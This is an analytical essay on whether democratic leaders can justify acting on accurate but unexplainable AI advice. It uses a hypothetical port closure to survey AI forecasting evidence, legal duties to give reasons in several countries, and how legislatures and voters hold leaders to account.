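# Public reason-giving and AI advice that leaders cannot explain

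## The claim and the terms it depends on

Public reason-giving is the practice in which officials give reasons for a decision to the people it binds. In democracies, it rests partly on custom and partly on law. Ministers answer questions in parliament, agencies publish the reasons for their rules, and courts can strike down some decisions that lack reasons. AI may strain this practice, because a system could one day advise on public matters more reliably than any human expert while nobody, including the leader, could explain why its advice is right. If democratic leaders may act only on reasons they can state, they would have to leave such advice unused, while rulers who owe explanations to fewer people could use it.

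Suppose a health ministry has an AI system that forecasts disease outbreaks. Officials have checked 300 of its forecasts against what later happened and found that all of them were correct. The system now recommends that the government close the country's main port for ten days to guard against an epidemic that no expert expects. Nobody can follow its reasoning. The minister believes it anyway and is ready to sign the order, but would then have to defend the closure to the legislature, to importers whose cargo is spoiling, to dockworkers who lose ten days of wages, and perhaps to a judge.

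The closure would be harder to defend if it worked. There would be no epidemic, and the public would see only the ships waiting offshore and the experts who said there was nothing to fear. A minister would normally turn to those same experts for support.

The system in this case is an adviser. It answers questions and recommends actions but carries none of them out, so the port stays open until the minister signs. The 300 checks are a form of validation, which means testing a system's outputs against known outcomes without knowing how it reaches them. Whether the minister ought to believe the forecast is a separate question. The problem here is what a minister who believes it should say in public.

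### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Leaders in democracies must give public reasons for major acts.
2. The best advice will often come without a reason that they can state.
3. "The adviser is reliable" does not count as a reason.
4. No other acceptable reason is available.

So leaders in democracies will often fail to act on the best advice they have. On this view, autocrats would act on such advice, because they can close a port without accounting for it to anyone. An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove its rulers through free and competitive elections.

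Tshilidzi Marwala states the first two premises together in *Rational Opacity*, a United Nations University essay of May 2026. He writes that democratic accountability depends on decisions that people can explain and contest, whereas with modern AI "We get the answer. We rarely get the reasoning." His examples are people whom a system refuses a loan, a welfare benefit or parole, and who have no meaningful way to appeal. Machines make such decisions about individuals in huge numbers, but the port closure is a single act by a named minister. Journalists can question that minister the same evening and hold them responsible, but the minister has no reasons to give.

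*The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, by the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), attributes to critics of current AI a worry closer to premise 3. Science and public debate both depend on people giving and assessing explanations, so a system could predict extremely reliably and still be unable to take part by giving reasons. Humans would have to work out the explanations that guide policy. Singer and Garzino Demo think that diverse teams of AI agents could meet the worry. Even if they are wrong, the worry leaves room to challenge premise 4, because a minister whose staff can work out an explanation in time has a reason after all.

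The argument has a gap, because premise 1 is about what leaders must do and the conclusion is about what they will do. A reason-giving duty is a legal or political obligation to state the grounds of a decision. The law imposes such duties on only some acts, and officials sometimes breach them. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that the minister gives more weight to the penalty for closing the port without giving reasons (defeat in the legislature, a court order, or loss of office) than to whatever the closure would save. That is plausible if the minister expects a mild disease, but much less so if the minister expects a hundred thousand deaths. In that case, the minister might close the port first and accept the consequences.

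The word "reason" must also keep the same meaning throughout the argument. A judge may accept a reason that voters or philosophers would reject. Suppose the law requires the minister only to state some rational ground for the order, and a court would accept the adviser's record as one. Premise 3 is then false as a claim about law. Replying that a government owes its citizens a better kind of reason would not rescue it, because that is a claim about political morality and needs a different version of premise 1. The argument therefore needs to be tested separately for law, electoral politics and moral legitimacy, and it could succeed in one and fail in the others.

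The comparative claim needs separate support because it assumes that no one an autocrat depends on, such as a general, a party colleague or a port manager, wants to know the reasons for the autocrat's decisions.

### What there is to explain

"Nobody can explain the advice" can mean three things. It can mean that nobody can explain how the system works, including what data trained it and what calculations turned this month's inputs into a recommendation. It can mean that nobody can explain why the advice is right. Such an explanation might be that a pathogen is spreading in certain foreign ports, that carriers show no symptoms for eight days, and that ships from those ports dock next week. Or it can mean that nobody can justify acting on the advice to other people. Justification involves questions that computer science and epidemiology cannot answer, such as whether ten days of lost trade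 is a fair price, or who compensates the dockworkers. Public justification is a demanding form of this, which requires defending a decision to the people it binds with reasons they can assess.

A minister can have one of these without the others. A complete trace of the system's arithmetic would show the minister how the recommendation came about, but might contain no recognisable facts about a ship or a disease. Conversely, people accept that a vaccine works without asking how the chief medical officer's brain reached that conclusion. Research into the inner workings of AI systems therefore helps the minister only to the extent that it yields facts about the epidemic or gives other people grounds they can examine for trusting the forecast. A minister who had all the facts could still fail to justify the closure, for instance if the order put the whole burden on the port's lowest-paid workers.

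Premise 3 depends on whether anyone can justify an act without any account of why the advice behind it is right. Anyone who thinks a good record is enough will say yes.

AI systems can also write out accounts of their own reasoning. Such an account solves the problem only if it is a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what actually produced the recommendation, or if people can check its claims about the world on their own merits.

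### Four kinds of unexplainable advice

Advice is unexplainable when the leader can give no reason for it, other than its source, that others could examine. People use the term loosely for four situations, and the minister's position differs in each.

The adviser may give no reasons. Its output is an instruction to close the port for ten days, perhaps with a probability, and the minister can cite only the system's name and track record.

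The adviser may instead give reasons that no human can check, as has happened in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each logical step, and was far too long for a person to read. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the check and declared "full confidence" a day later. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

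Mathematicians could accept the result because the claim was exact and a simple, well-understood program could check it. No program can check a decision to close a port in the same way. A machine can confirm that a conclusion about an epidemic follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to investigate whether those assumptions about sailors, viruses and ships are true. The example also suggests that this kind of opacity may not last. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which a team of specialists could at least read. But a minister with days to decide may not be able to wait for a shorter version.

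The minister's position is more familiar when only specialists can check the reasons. Suppose the recommendation rests on an analysis of viral genomes in harbour sewage that a dozen people in the country can follow. If they review it and change their minds, the minister can say that the country's epidemiologists have examined the evidence and support the closure, much as ministers do now about reactor safety. Strictly speaking, this advice is explainable, since people other than the leader can examine the reason. It still belongs in the group because the dockworker cannot examine it, and some theories of public justification require reasons that the dockworker can assess.

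Finally, a leader may understand a reason but be unable to give it publicly. The adviser may have inferred the epidemic from messages sent by an informant in a neighbouring government whom publication would expose, or announcing the danger may cause infected people to flee across the border before the order takes effect. Intelligence services and central banks gave leaders such reasons long before AI, and governments have ways to handle them, such as closed committee hearings. These arrangements require a reason that somebody can disclose in private, so they do not help a minister whose adviser gave none.

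The port case leaves open whether the adviser gives no reasons or gives reasons that can't be understood. Either way, the minister has only the record on the day of the announcement.

### The oracle and its owner

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "oracle" for a system that only answers questions, rather than one that carries out commands or pursues goals in the world by itself. The design appeals to people who fear that machines will act out of control, because a human decides whether to act on the answers. Bostrom also recognised that an oracle could give its operator great power. That power depends on someone acting on the answers, since even a perfect forecast of an epidemic changes nothing until somebody takes a step such as closing a port. Owners who can act alone turn answers into gains quickly. One developer at the forecasting startup Preseen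 turned $35 into $1.94m in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A trader does not have to explain a bet to anyone, but a government needs other people to obey, pay or vote. If the four premises hold, a democracy that owned the best oracle in the world would get less out of it than a hedge fund or an autocracy would.

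### How far present systems come as advisers

Most of the evidence about AI advisers concerns forecasting. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs took second and fifth place in a field of hundreds. One question was similar to the port case: whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius. Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and that the cup's four-month horizon means its results don't show how well AIs forecast over years.

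Metaculus, which runs the cup, had made a more controlled comparison earlier in the year, matching a team of bots against a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The bots had scored −20.03 in the previous such contest, in 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

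In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that, as the institute says, grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone, without the team discussion that improves their results, and that questions such as whether July would be the warmest on record are unlike those that decision-makers ask. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the comparison, but its point about the questions is sound, and it is the one that bears on policy.

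Today's AI forecasters can give reasons for their forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked one system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it returned 7% and four written reasons. One was that more than 200 viruses cause colds and fifty years of vaccine work had failed, which any reader can dispute. Premise 2 is therefore a prediction about later and better systems, whose advice would rest on more than they or their users could put into words that others can assess.

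The port adviser is also idealised in another way. Present systems give probabilities, and a 7% forecast is not a miss just because the event happens. A record of 300 forecasts without a miss implies yes-or-no predictions that always came true. Some events may be too chaotic for any forecaster to predict that reliably, as the weather is more than about 15 days ahead.

More important for the minister, a forecast is not yet advice. "An epidemic is coming" and "closing the port will prevent it" are separate claims, and none of the 300 checks tested the second. To recommend the closure the adviser has to estimate a causal difference:

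P(epidemic | do(port open)) − P(epidemic | do(port closed))

Here "do" means that somebody brings about a state of affairs rather than just observing it. The distinction matters because governments tend to close ports when disease is already near, so closures would coincide with epidemics in the historical record even if every closure had helped. Only one of the two terms can be observed, because the port is either open or closed during those ten days.

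There is little evidence on how well AI systems handle such questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026), Alexander reported on his conversations with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute had tested conditional forecasts ("if this happens, how likely is that?") about a year before and found the systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters. Alexander found no studies of truly causal forecasts outside a game.

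*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game related to Civilization. Lee and colleagues save a game at turn 60, change one thing (a civilisation's form of government, or the gold in its treasury), play both versions on, and score forecasts against what happens in each. This lets them observe both outcomes, whereas in the real world only one can be observed. They call the causal part a demonstration, and warn that skill against rule-based opponents may not carry over to adaptive, human-like ones. Error on numerical questions grew almost fivefold between forecasts 30 turns ahead and forecasts 210 turns ahead.

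The strongest evidence on real policies comes from Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* She gave language models the published plans of economic studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended, and asked them to predict the size of the effects. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely an outcome varies), compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. The models' stated ranges of uncertainty were also about as wide as they should have been. This is real skill at predicting what interventions do. But 37 of the 39 studies she collected were randomised trials, which compare groups drawn by lot and cannot be run on a decision such as closing a country's only main port. Researchers could also plan the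 interventions in those trials in advance and describe them in detail.

The port adviser would also have to be right where informed opinion is wrong, and the evidence that AI can do this is mixed. *Not So Fast* cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system that relied heavily on market prices to forecast American interest-rate decisions did no better than the market. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on published findings in economics and social science and found that they fail systematically on counter-intuitive cases. By contrast, the startup FutureSearch bets only where its AI disagrees with the Kalshi market, and its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September. But that is one portfolio over one summer, and it bet only on questions that people had already thought worth listing on a market.

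## Which official decisions must legally be explained

Whether the minister who wants to close the port must legally give reasons depends on the country, and can also depend on who signs the order. The United States is a useful place to start because its law requires a lot of explanation from some officials and almost none from others.

### Notice, comment and the statement of reasons

Congress leaves much of American regulation to agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how they make rules. Under Section 553 (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*), an agency first publishes a notice that cites its legal authority and describes the proposed rule or the issues involved. It then lets interested people send in data, views and arguments. After considering these, it issues the rule with a "concise general statement"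 of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

The text of the section requires little more than that. Judges have required fuller explanations under another section, which requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". American courts now use arbitrary-and-capricious review to strike down agency decisions that are unreasoned or badly explained.

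The leading case is *State Farm* (1983). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had withdrawn a rule that required automatic seatbelts or airbags in new cars, and insurers sued. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the withdrawal was arbitrary because the agency had not given an adequate basis and explanation for it. The law professor Pierce, in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, sets out the standard the Court announced. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Its rule will normally fail if the agency

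1. relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
2. ignored an important part of the problem,
3. gave an explanation that the evidence before it contradicts, or
4. reached a result too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

Judges are supposed to review an agency's explanation without judging whether its policy is wise. Bolinder (2026) takes a strong version of this view, arguing that even an unwise action should survive if the agency has explained it and connected it rationally to the statute's purpose. He adds that a court must first decide whether the statute gave the agency the power to act. For example, a court would decide whether the law lets a health agency close ports before reviewing the agency's reasons for closing them.

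The second and third failures look the most dangerous for an agency that closed the port on the adviser's word. The second includes failing to consider alternatives, such as testing crews or holding ships offshore for eight days. According to the Michigan Law Review article *Responding to Alternatives*, the duty to respond to alternatives was the Supreme Court's main ground for blocking the first Trump administration's attempt to end DACA, which protects from deportation some people who came to the country as children. The third failure is a problem because every expert whose opinion is in the agency's file expects no epidemic. The agency could avoid it only if the adviser's forecast also counted as evidence, which depends on how judges treat predictions from a system nobody can explain.

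Lower courts have added duties to the three steps. According to Pierce, these include disclosing in the notice the data the agency relies on and answering all well-supported criticism in the final statement. In an ordinary rulemaking, the importers would hire epidemiologists to write that criticism. An agency that knew why the forecast was right could answer them point by point, but one that knew only the adviser's track record would have to give the same answer to every point.

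### Held to the reasons of the day

A court also judges an agency by the explanation it gave when it acted. This is the *Chenery* rule, which comes from two U.S. Supreme Court rulings on one dispute. Managers of the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, bought its preferred stock while they were reorganising the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the securities industry, made them surrender the shares at cost plus dividends, on the ground that judge-made principles of fairness forbade the purchases. In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the justices found that those principles did not support the order and refused to uphold it, even though the Commission might have been able to justify the same order under its own statute. The Commission then reached the same result from the statute and its own experience of managers' conflicts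 of interest, and the justices upheld that order in 1947.

The U.S. Supreme Court has written that a court must judge an agency's decision "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency". The agency must also state those grounds clearly enough that the court doesn't have to guess at them. Neither requirement concerns style, since the Court had already said in 1943 that it did not require any particular manner of justification. The rule is still in force. In 2023 the Court reversed an appeals court that had upheld a federal regulator's sanctions against a banker on a legal rationale that the regulator had not adopted.

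Under the rule, an agency cannot act first and find its explanation later. Suppose an agency closes the port, and on the sixth day its virologists find the pathogen in a ship's crew. The closure now looks wise for public health, but the agency could not use the finding in court to defend its original order. It could issue a second order based on the finding, as the Commission did, but by then only four days of the closure would remain. Inventing a reason on the first day would be no safer, because courts can reject contrived reasons, as the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

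The Act lets an agency skip notice, comment and the 30-day wait if it finds good cause, for example that the usual procedure is "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". A ten-day closure would surely qualify if an epidemic were on its way. But the agency must publish that finding with a brief statement of its reasons. Here the reason would be the epidemic, and the agency has only the adviser's word that one is coming. The closure would also still be subject to arbitrary-and-capricious review.

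The American duty to explain may not stay this strong, because so little of it is in the statute. Pierce points out that when Congress passed the Act, the Supreme Court had most recently interpreted "arbitrary and capricious" in a 1935 case, *Pacific States Box & Basket Co. v. White*. The Court upheld an agency's action in that case solely because its lawyer argued that the agency might have had a plausible justification. Under that test, a port agency would need only its lawyer to offer a plausible justification. Four justices in *State Farm* thought the election of a new administration was a perfectly good reason for an agency to reconsider its rules. In 2008 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the duty to disclose underlying studies had no basis in the text of section 553. Pierce thinks the Court could cut back the whole doctrine on such grounds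 but hopes it won't. In a unanimous 2025 ruling, the Court relied on the duty to explain changes of position.

### European duties, broad and narrow

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legislation, as well as administrative decisions, to state the reasons behind it, which is why EU regulations open with pages of numbered recitals. The Court of Justice can annul an act whose stated reasons are inadequate, but it asks less of general measures than of decisions that single somebody out. A general measure need only describe the situation that led to it and the aims it pursues. A regulation that closed ports to ships from an infected region could probably meet that standard with a few sentences about the danger. How the institutions knew of the danger would matter more if somebody claimed they had made a manifest error.

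The United Kingdom has no general duty to explain official decisions. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) quotes Lord Mustill in *Doody*, a 1993 case about prisoners serving life sentences, who said that the law recognised no such duty but that courts could imply one in appropriate circumstances. Courts have done so in a growing number of cases. In *Lonrho* (1989) the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a minister's silence proves nothing by itself, but that a court may infer the minister had no rational reason if all the other known facts point overwhelmingly towards a different decision. The port case comes close to meeting that condition, since every expert favours a different decision.

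France requires officials to explain only some of their decisions. In 2004 its Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes against the constitution, held that the constitution does not by itself oblige administrators to explain decisions other than punishments. Statutes require written legal and factual grounds mainly for decisions that go against an individual, and let officials withhold those grounds to protect national defence, foreign policy or public order, among other things. Denmark and Germany have more general duties to explain, as Olsen and colleagues show. A Danish authority must name the legal rule, the main considerations behind any use of discretion, and the facts that weighed heavily, and its explanation must be truthful. When one authority refused a disabled couple artificial insemination without saying why, the Danish ombudsman criticised it for not mentioning their condition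 and how it might affect their ability to care for a child. In Germany, the prevailing view is that the wider an official's discretion, the more detailed the explanation must be.

None of these duties requires officials to explain how they reached a decision in their own heads. Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, argues that the law requires the legal basis of a decision, in a form that the person affected can use to appeal, and has never required a causal account of what happened in anyone's brain. He would hold machines to the same standard, though he concedes that harder cases may need a higher one. If he is right, a system's opacity is no legal obstacle in many routine cases. An official who refuses a benefit because the applicant is 17 and the minimum age is 18 has given a complete explanation, even if an opaque system sorted the file.

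The argument doesn't apply to the port. In the benefit case anyone can check the applicant's age, but only the adviser has asserted that an epidemic is coming, which is the fact that would justify the closure. A truthful Danish-style explanation would have to cite as decisive a fact that the minister cannot confirm.

In 2018 France's Constitutional Council upheld, with conditions, a law that let public bodies take some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The official responsible must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm processed their case. Public bodies therefore may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that official's control and validation. A system that learns once and then stays fixed while officials test it might still be allowed if they could explain its results.

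German law instead prohibits fully automated decisions wherever the official has discretion. Both rules are aimed at automated decisions, but the port adviser only makes recommendations, and the closure is not a decision about an individual. A minister who reads the recommendation and signs it satisfies both rules, even with no means of judging the advice. Olsen and colleagues describe the worry that a human in this position becomes a rubber stamp, but neither the French ruling nor the German provision would prevent that in the port case.

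### Presidents, armed forces and legislatures

The widest gap in the American legal duty to explain official decisions concerns the president, who is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. After the 1990 census, the Secretary of Commerce counted overseas military personnel in state populations, which moved one seat in the House of Representatives from Massachusetts to Washington State. A trial court found the Secretary's decision arbitrary and capricious, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). It held that there was no "final agency action" to review because the Secretary had only reported figures to the president, who made the final calculation.

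Two years later the same reasoning defeated a challenge to the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dalton v. Specter*. The challengers claimed that the Secretary had not given the commission reviewing his recommendations all the information behind them, and that the commission had failed to hold public hearings. The Court held that the recommendations were not final and that the Act did not let it review the president's approval of them. In both cases the challengers objected to the advice, but courts could not review it under the Act because the president made the final decision. Courts would be equally unable to review an AI adviser's recommendations to the president under the Act, though challengers could still argue that the president's order violated the constitution.

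Kovacs, in *Constraining the Statutory President*, stresses that this freedom holds even when the president uses powers that Congress granted by statute, although an agency with the same powers would have to give notice, consider comments and explain itself. Pierce cites a count of 137 statutes that let the president act directly, and observes that President Trump has taken most of the important actions of his second term this way. Both want the law to change. Pierce would extend the duty to presidents so that policy does not change sharply with every election, and Kovacs thinks *Franklin* misread the Act. *Constraining the Statutory President* argues that if the Act had bound the president, both the process and the outcome would have been different in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), where the Supreme Court upheld an order that barred immigration from several mostly Muslim countries. The president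 had published twelve pages of reasons for that order, so a leader with no legal duty to explain may still choose to do so.

The Administrative Procedure Act's exemption for "a military or foreign affairs function" lifts only the requirements of section 553, which are notice, comment and a statement of basis and purpose. Courts can still review exempt rules under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. But the Act's definition of an agency excludes military authority in the field in time of war, and the Act rules out review where a statute commits a decision to an agency's discretion.

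American legislatures do not have to give the courts reasons for their laws either. *FCC v. Beach* (1993) concerned a federal law that exempted some satellite television systems, but not others, from local franchise rules. The Supreme Court held that it never requires a legislature to state its reasons for a statute, and that a rational guess at those reasons is enough, even without evidence. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Court regularly upholds federal legislation on grounds that Congress never stated, but does not do the same for agency decisions. Congress could therefore close the port by statute on the adviser's recommendation without saying why, though its members would still have to convince one another.

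### Reasons given in secret

Officials who don't have to explain a decision to the public may still have to explain it to people cleared to see classified information. Deeks's 2020 article *Secret Reason-Giving* describes how the American executive branch explains classified decisions to courts, to Congress and within its own ranks. When the Justice Department wants to conduct foreign-intelligence surveillance, it gives its reasons to a special court in closed session. If the government freezes someone's assets based on classified evidence, it may show that evidence to the judge alone. A president who approves a covert action must notify Congress as soon as possible, state the legal basis, and explain in writing any decision to tell only a few members.

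Some of the executive's internal rules would be an obstacle to using unexplainable advice. An FBI agent who wants a bank's or telephone company's records through a national security letter, a kind of subpoena that needs no judge, must explain in writing why the investigation is justified and why the records are relevant. Writing that the system picked out a particular number would not be enough. President Obama's 2013 guidance on strikes against terrorists required officials who proposed killing anyone other than an identified high-value target to explain why this was necessary. But the executive wrote both rules, and a later president can change them.

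Deeks argues that giving reasons in secret improves decisions and restrains the people who make them, compared with giving no reasons at all, though she accepts that public reasons are almost always better. Outsiders must rely on what she calls transitive trust. For example, a person whose assets the government has frozen never sees the evidence and has to trust the judge to weigh it on their behalf. Whoever reviews the reasons may also care about different things from the public, since a court tends to ask whether an action was legal, while the public may ask whether it was right. Sceptics say secret reasons only justify decisions that officials have already made.

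Even when an AI adviser has given no reasons, a committee with security clearance could examine its record in a closed hearing. The committee could read the full log of 300 forecasts, including any about foreign governments, and question the officials who checked them. The public could then trust the committee's judgement without seeing the record. This may be the fullest public justification possible for secret uses of AI.

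Before a congressional committee can ask for an explanation of AI advice, it has to know that officials used AI. Deeks (2025), in *The Double Black Box*, argues that national-security secrecy and the opacity of AI make each other worse. According to Patel's (2025) review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Deeks shows that members of Congress may not know whether officials used AI to produce a key intelligence report, and that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data that trained a system, especially if a contractor did the training. Deeks proposes a statute with reporting duties modelled on those for covert action, notice to Congress of certain AI decisions, and a joint congressional committee on AI. Patel points out that such notices suit separate events, whereas a system that supports commanders may run day and night. Deeks's model would work well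 for advice that one port is about to close, but not for daily advice on a hundred smaller matters.

Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that Martin Lederman of Georgetown University asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. The question is fair, because overseers rarely learn exactly how a secret technique works and often have to judge it by its past reliability. But the person who runs a spy can usually say how the spy learned something, while nobody in the government could say how the port adviser reached its conclusions.

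### Two ways to close the port

Premise 1, that leaders must give public reasons for major acts, therefore fails as a general statement of law. American law puts its heaviest duty to give reasons on a car-safety regulator and a much lighter one on a president deciding whether to bomb a missile site. Similarly, the duty in Article 296 formally covers the EU's foreign-policy decisions, but the Court of Justice has almost no power to review them, apart from sanctions against particular people and firms. War, sanctions and emergencies are also where a superhuman adviser might be most useful, because the stakes are high, time is short, and the relevant facts are scattered or hidden by an adversary.

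Agencies' work also matters a great deal. Airbags, the subject of *State Farm*, have saved tens of thousands of American lives. An AI adviser that could design better rules on air pollution or medicines might do as much good as one that advised on a crisis, and the legal duty to explain applies in full to those rules.

If an American health agency orders the closure, it needs a statute that covers ports, and it can use the emergency exception to skip notice and comment. It must publish its reasons when it signs the order, and it must stand by them. Importers can ask a judge within days to block the closure temporarily, so it might end on day three, and the agency's lawyers would warn the agency head of this before the signing. The premise holds here, because the law requires a reason and a court can enforce that requirement while the closure is in effect. But if the judge refused to block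 it, the ten days would be over long before any full ruling.

Suppose the president orders it under emergency powers. The order needs a statute or a constitutional power behind it, and some statutes set conditions. The one in *Trump v. Hawaii* requires the president to find that the entry of certain foreigners would be detrimental to the country's interests, which a president can do in a sentence. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use for sanctions, also requires a report to Congress on why the situation is a threat and why the measures are necessary. But the report goes to Congress, and the Administrative Procedure Act gives courts no way to test whether its reasons are good. Importers might sue the agencies that turn ships away, but the agencies would reply that they were carrying out the president's order.

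A British prime minister would have less freedom to act without giving reasons. In 2019 Boris Johnson advised the Queen to suspend Parliament for five weeks. No general rule obliged him to explain why, but the Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful, partly because the government had given it no reason that could justify suspending Parliament for that long. Suspending Parliament is a far graver constitutional matter than closing a port, so the comparison is limited. Still, a British court can ask a head of government to justify a decision, and can treat the lack of a justification as decisive.

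In the United States, the difference between the two orders gives an administration that trusts the adviser a legal incentive to move the decision from the health agency to the president, even though the agency employs the people best able to check the forecast.

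## What legislatures and voters demand from leaders

A president who closes the port by emergency order may never have to justify the closure to a judge, but reporters would ask about it that evening and Congress would ask that week. In a parliamentary system, the members asking the questions can also remove the government. No court enforces the duty to answer reporters or legislators. If leaders in democracies must give public reasons for major acts, as premise 1 holds, then in politics that obligation has to come from the consequences they face for refusing.

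### Questions, hearings and votes

In the British House of Commons, the minister would probably make a statement on the day of the closure and then take questions. MPs can't force a minister to give a good answer, and the minister may decline to answer, for example on grounds of national security, but MPs can keep asking in front of the cameras. Suppose the minister says that an AI system has forecast an epidemic. One MP asks what the forecast is based on, another asks what the chief medical officer advised, and a third asks whether the government will follow the system's advice next time as well. The minister can't answer the first question, and the true answer to the second is that the chief medical officer saw no danger. Making up a better answer would be risky, because by convention a minister who knowingly misleads the Commons has to resign.

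A committee hearing is harder on the minister because the committee can call other witnesses, and here it would call the epidemiologists. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* gives examples of senior American officers whose views became prominent in public debate, including General Eric Shinseki, who voiced concern about troop levels in Iraq when he testified to the Senate in 2003.

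A committee might also want to question the adviser. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports that the Finnish Parliament held an experimental hearing in 2021 in which GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, simulated expert testimony. Such a hearing would help the minister if the port adviser gave facts that members could check, such as the names of infected ships, but members would learn nothing new if it could only repeat its forecast.

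Votes on war are the closest parallel in ordinary politics to the port case, because the stakes are high and members usually can't see all the evidence. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, Prime Minister David Cameron asked the Commons to back military action against Syria in principle. His government published a letter in which the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, judged it highly likely that the Syrian regime was responsible. MPs defeated the motion by 285 votes to 272. Cameron could lawfully have ordered strikes anyway, but he dropped the plan. In April 2018, Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syria without a vote and defended them in the Commons two days later. She told MPs that she could not share much of the intelligence behind the decision, and she stayed in office.

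The two cases differed in many other ways, but they suggest that it matters when leaders must give their reasons. MPs who vote before a leader acts can block the act if they find the case for it weak, but afterwards they can only punish the leader. A leader who cannot explain the advice they received therefore has a motive to act first, and the rules often permit it. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours, explaining why this was necessary, but the forces will usually have arrived by then. In Germany the Bundestag must approve military deployments abroad, but in an emergency the government may deploy first and ask at once for approval, and must bring the troops home if the Bundestag refuses. In England ministers made many of the Covid-19 lockdown rules under an emergency procedure that gave Parliament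 28 days to approve them, so a ten-day port closure made in the same way could expire before Parliament voted on it.

Elections come later still, and voters judge a whole government at once, so a grievance about the port competes with taxes and hospitals. Voters can also change their minds about a justification after the event. Maxey (2025) describes how the American public first responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with unprecedented support for executive authority and military action, then questioned the justifications for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq as time passed. The White House used the early support to expand presidential power. A leader can therefore do a great deal before the public examines the reasons.

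In politics, then, premise 1 means that leaders can make decisions they can't explain, but doing so damages them politically, to varying degrees. A prime minister with a majority of 150 could probably survive hostile questioning in the Commons over ten days of delayed cargo. One who depends on a small coalition partner whose voters include the dockworkers might not. The damage also depends on whether the prime minister can name a source the public already trusts, which is how leaders often defend decisions they can't fully explain.

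### "My advisers recommended it"

Leaders often cite their advisers, and doing so seems to help them. In an experiment described on the *Journal of Politics* blog, researchers gave a national sample of Americans a hypothetical president's statement about a possible counterterrorism raid. The president said he had based his decision on the recommendation of his National Security Advisor, who was randomly described as either a general or a civilian. The researchers concluded that citing military advice strengthens civilian leaders even when the operation fails.

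This experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing "my adviser recommended it" as a public reason, and it suggests that an adviser's identity can partly substitute for an argument. But it compared two kinds of human adviser, not a president who cited an adviser with one who explained the case for the raid, so it can't show how much support a leader loses by giving no explanation. Generals also differ from the port adviser in that people know roughly how someone becomes a general, a committee can summon one, and a general who disagrees with the president's account can say so or resign.

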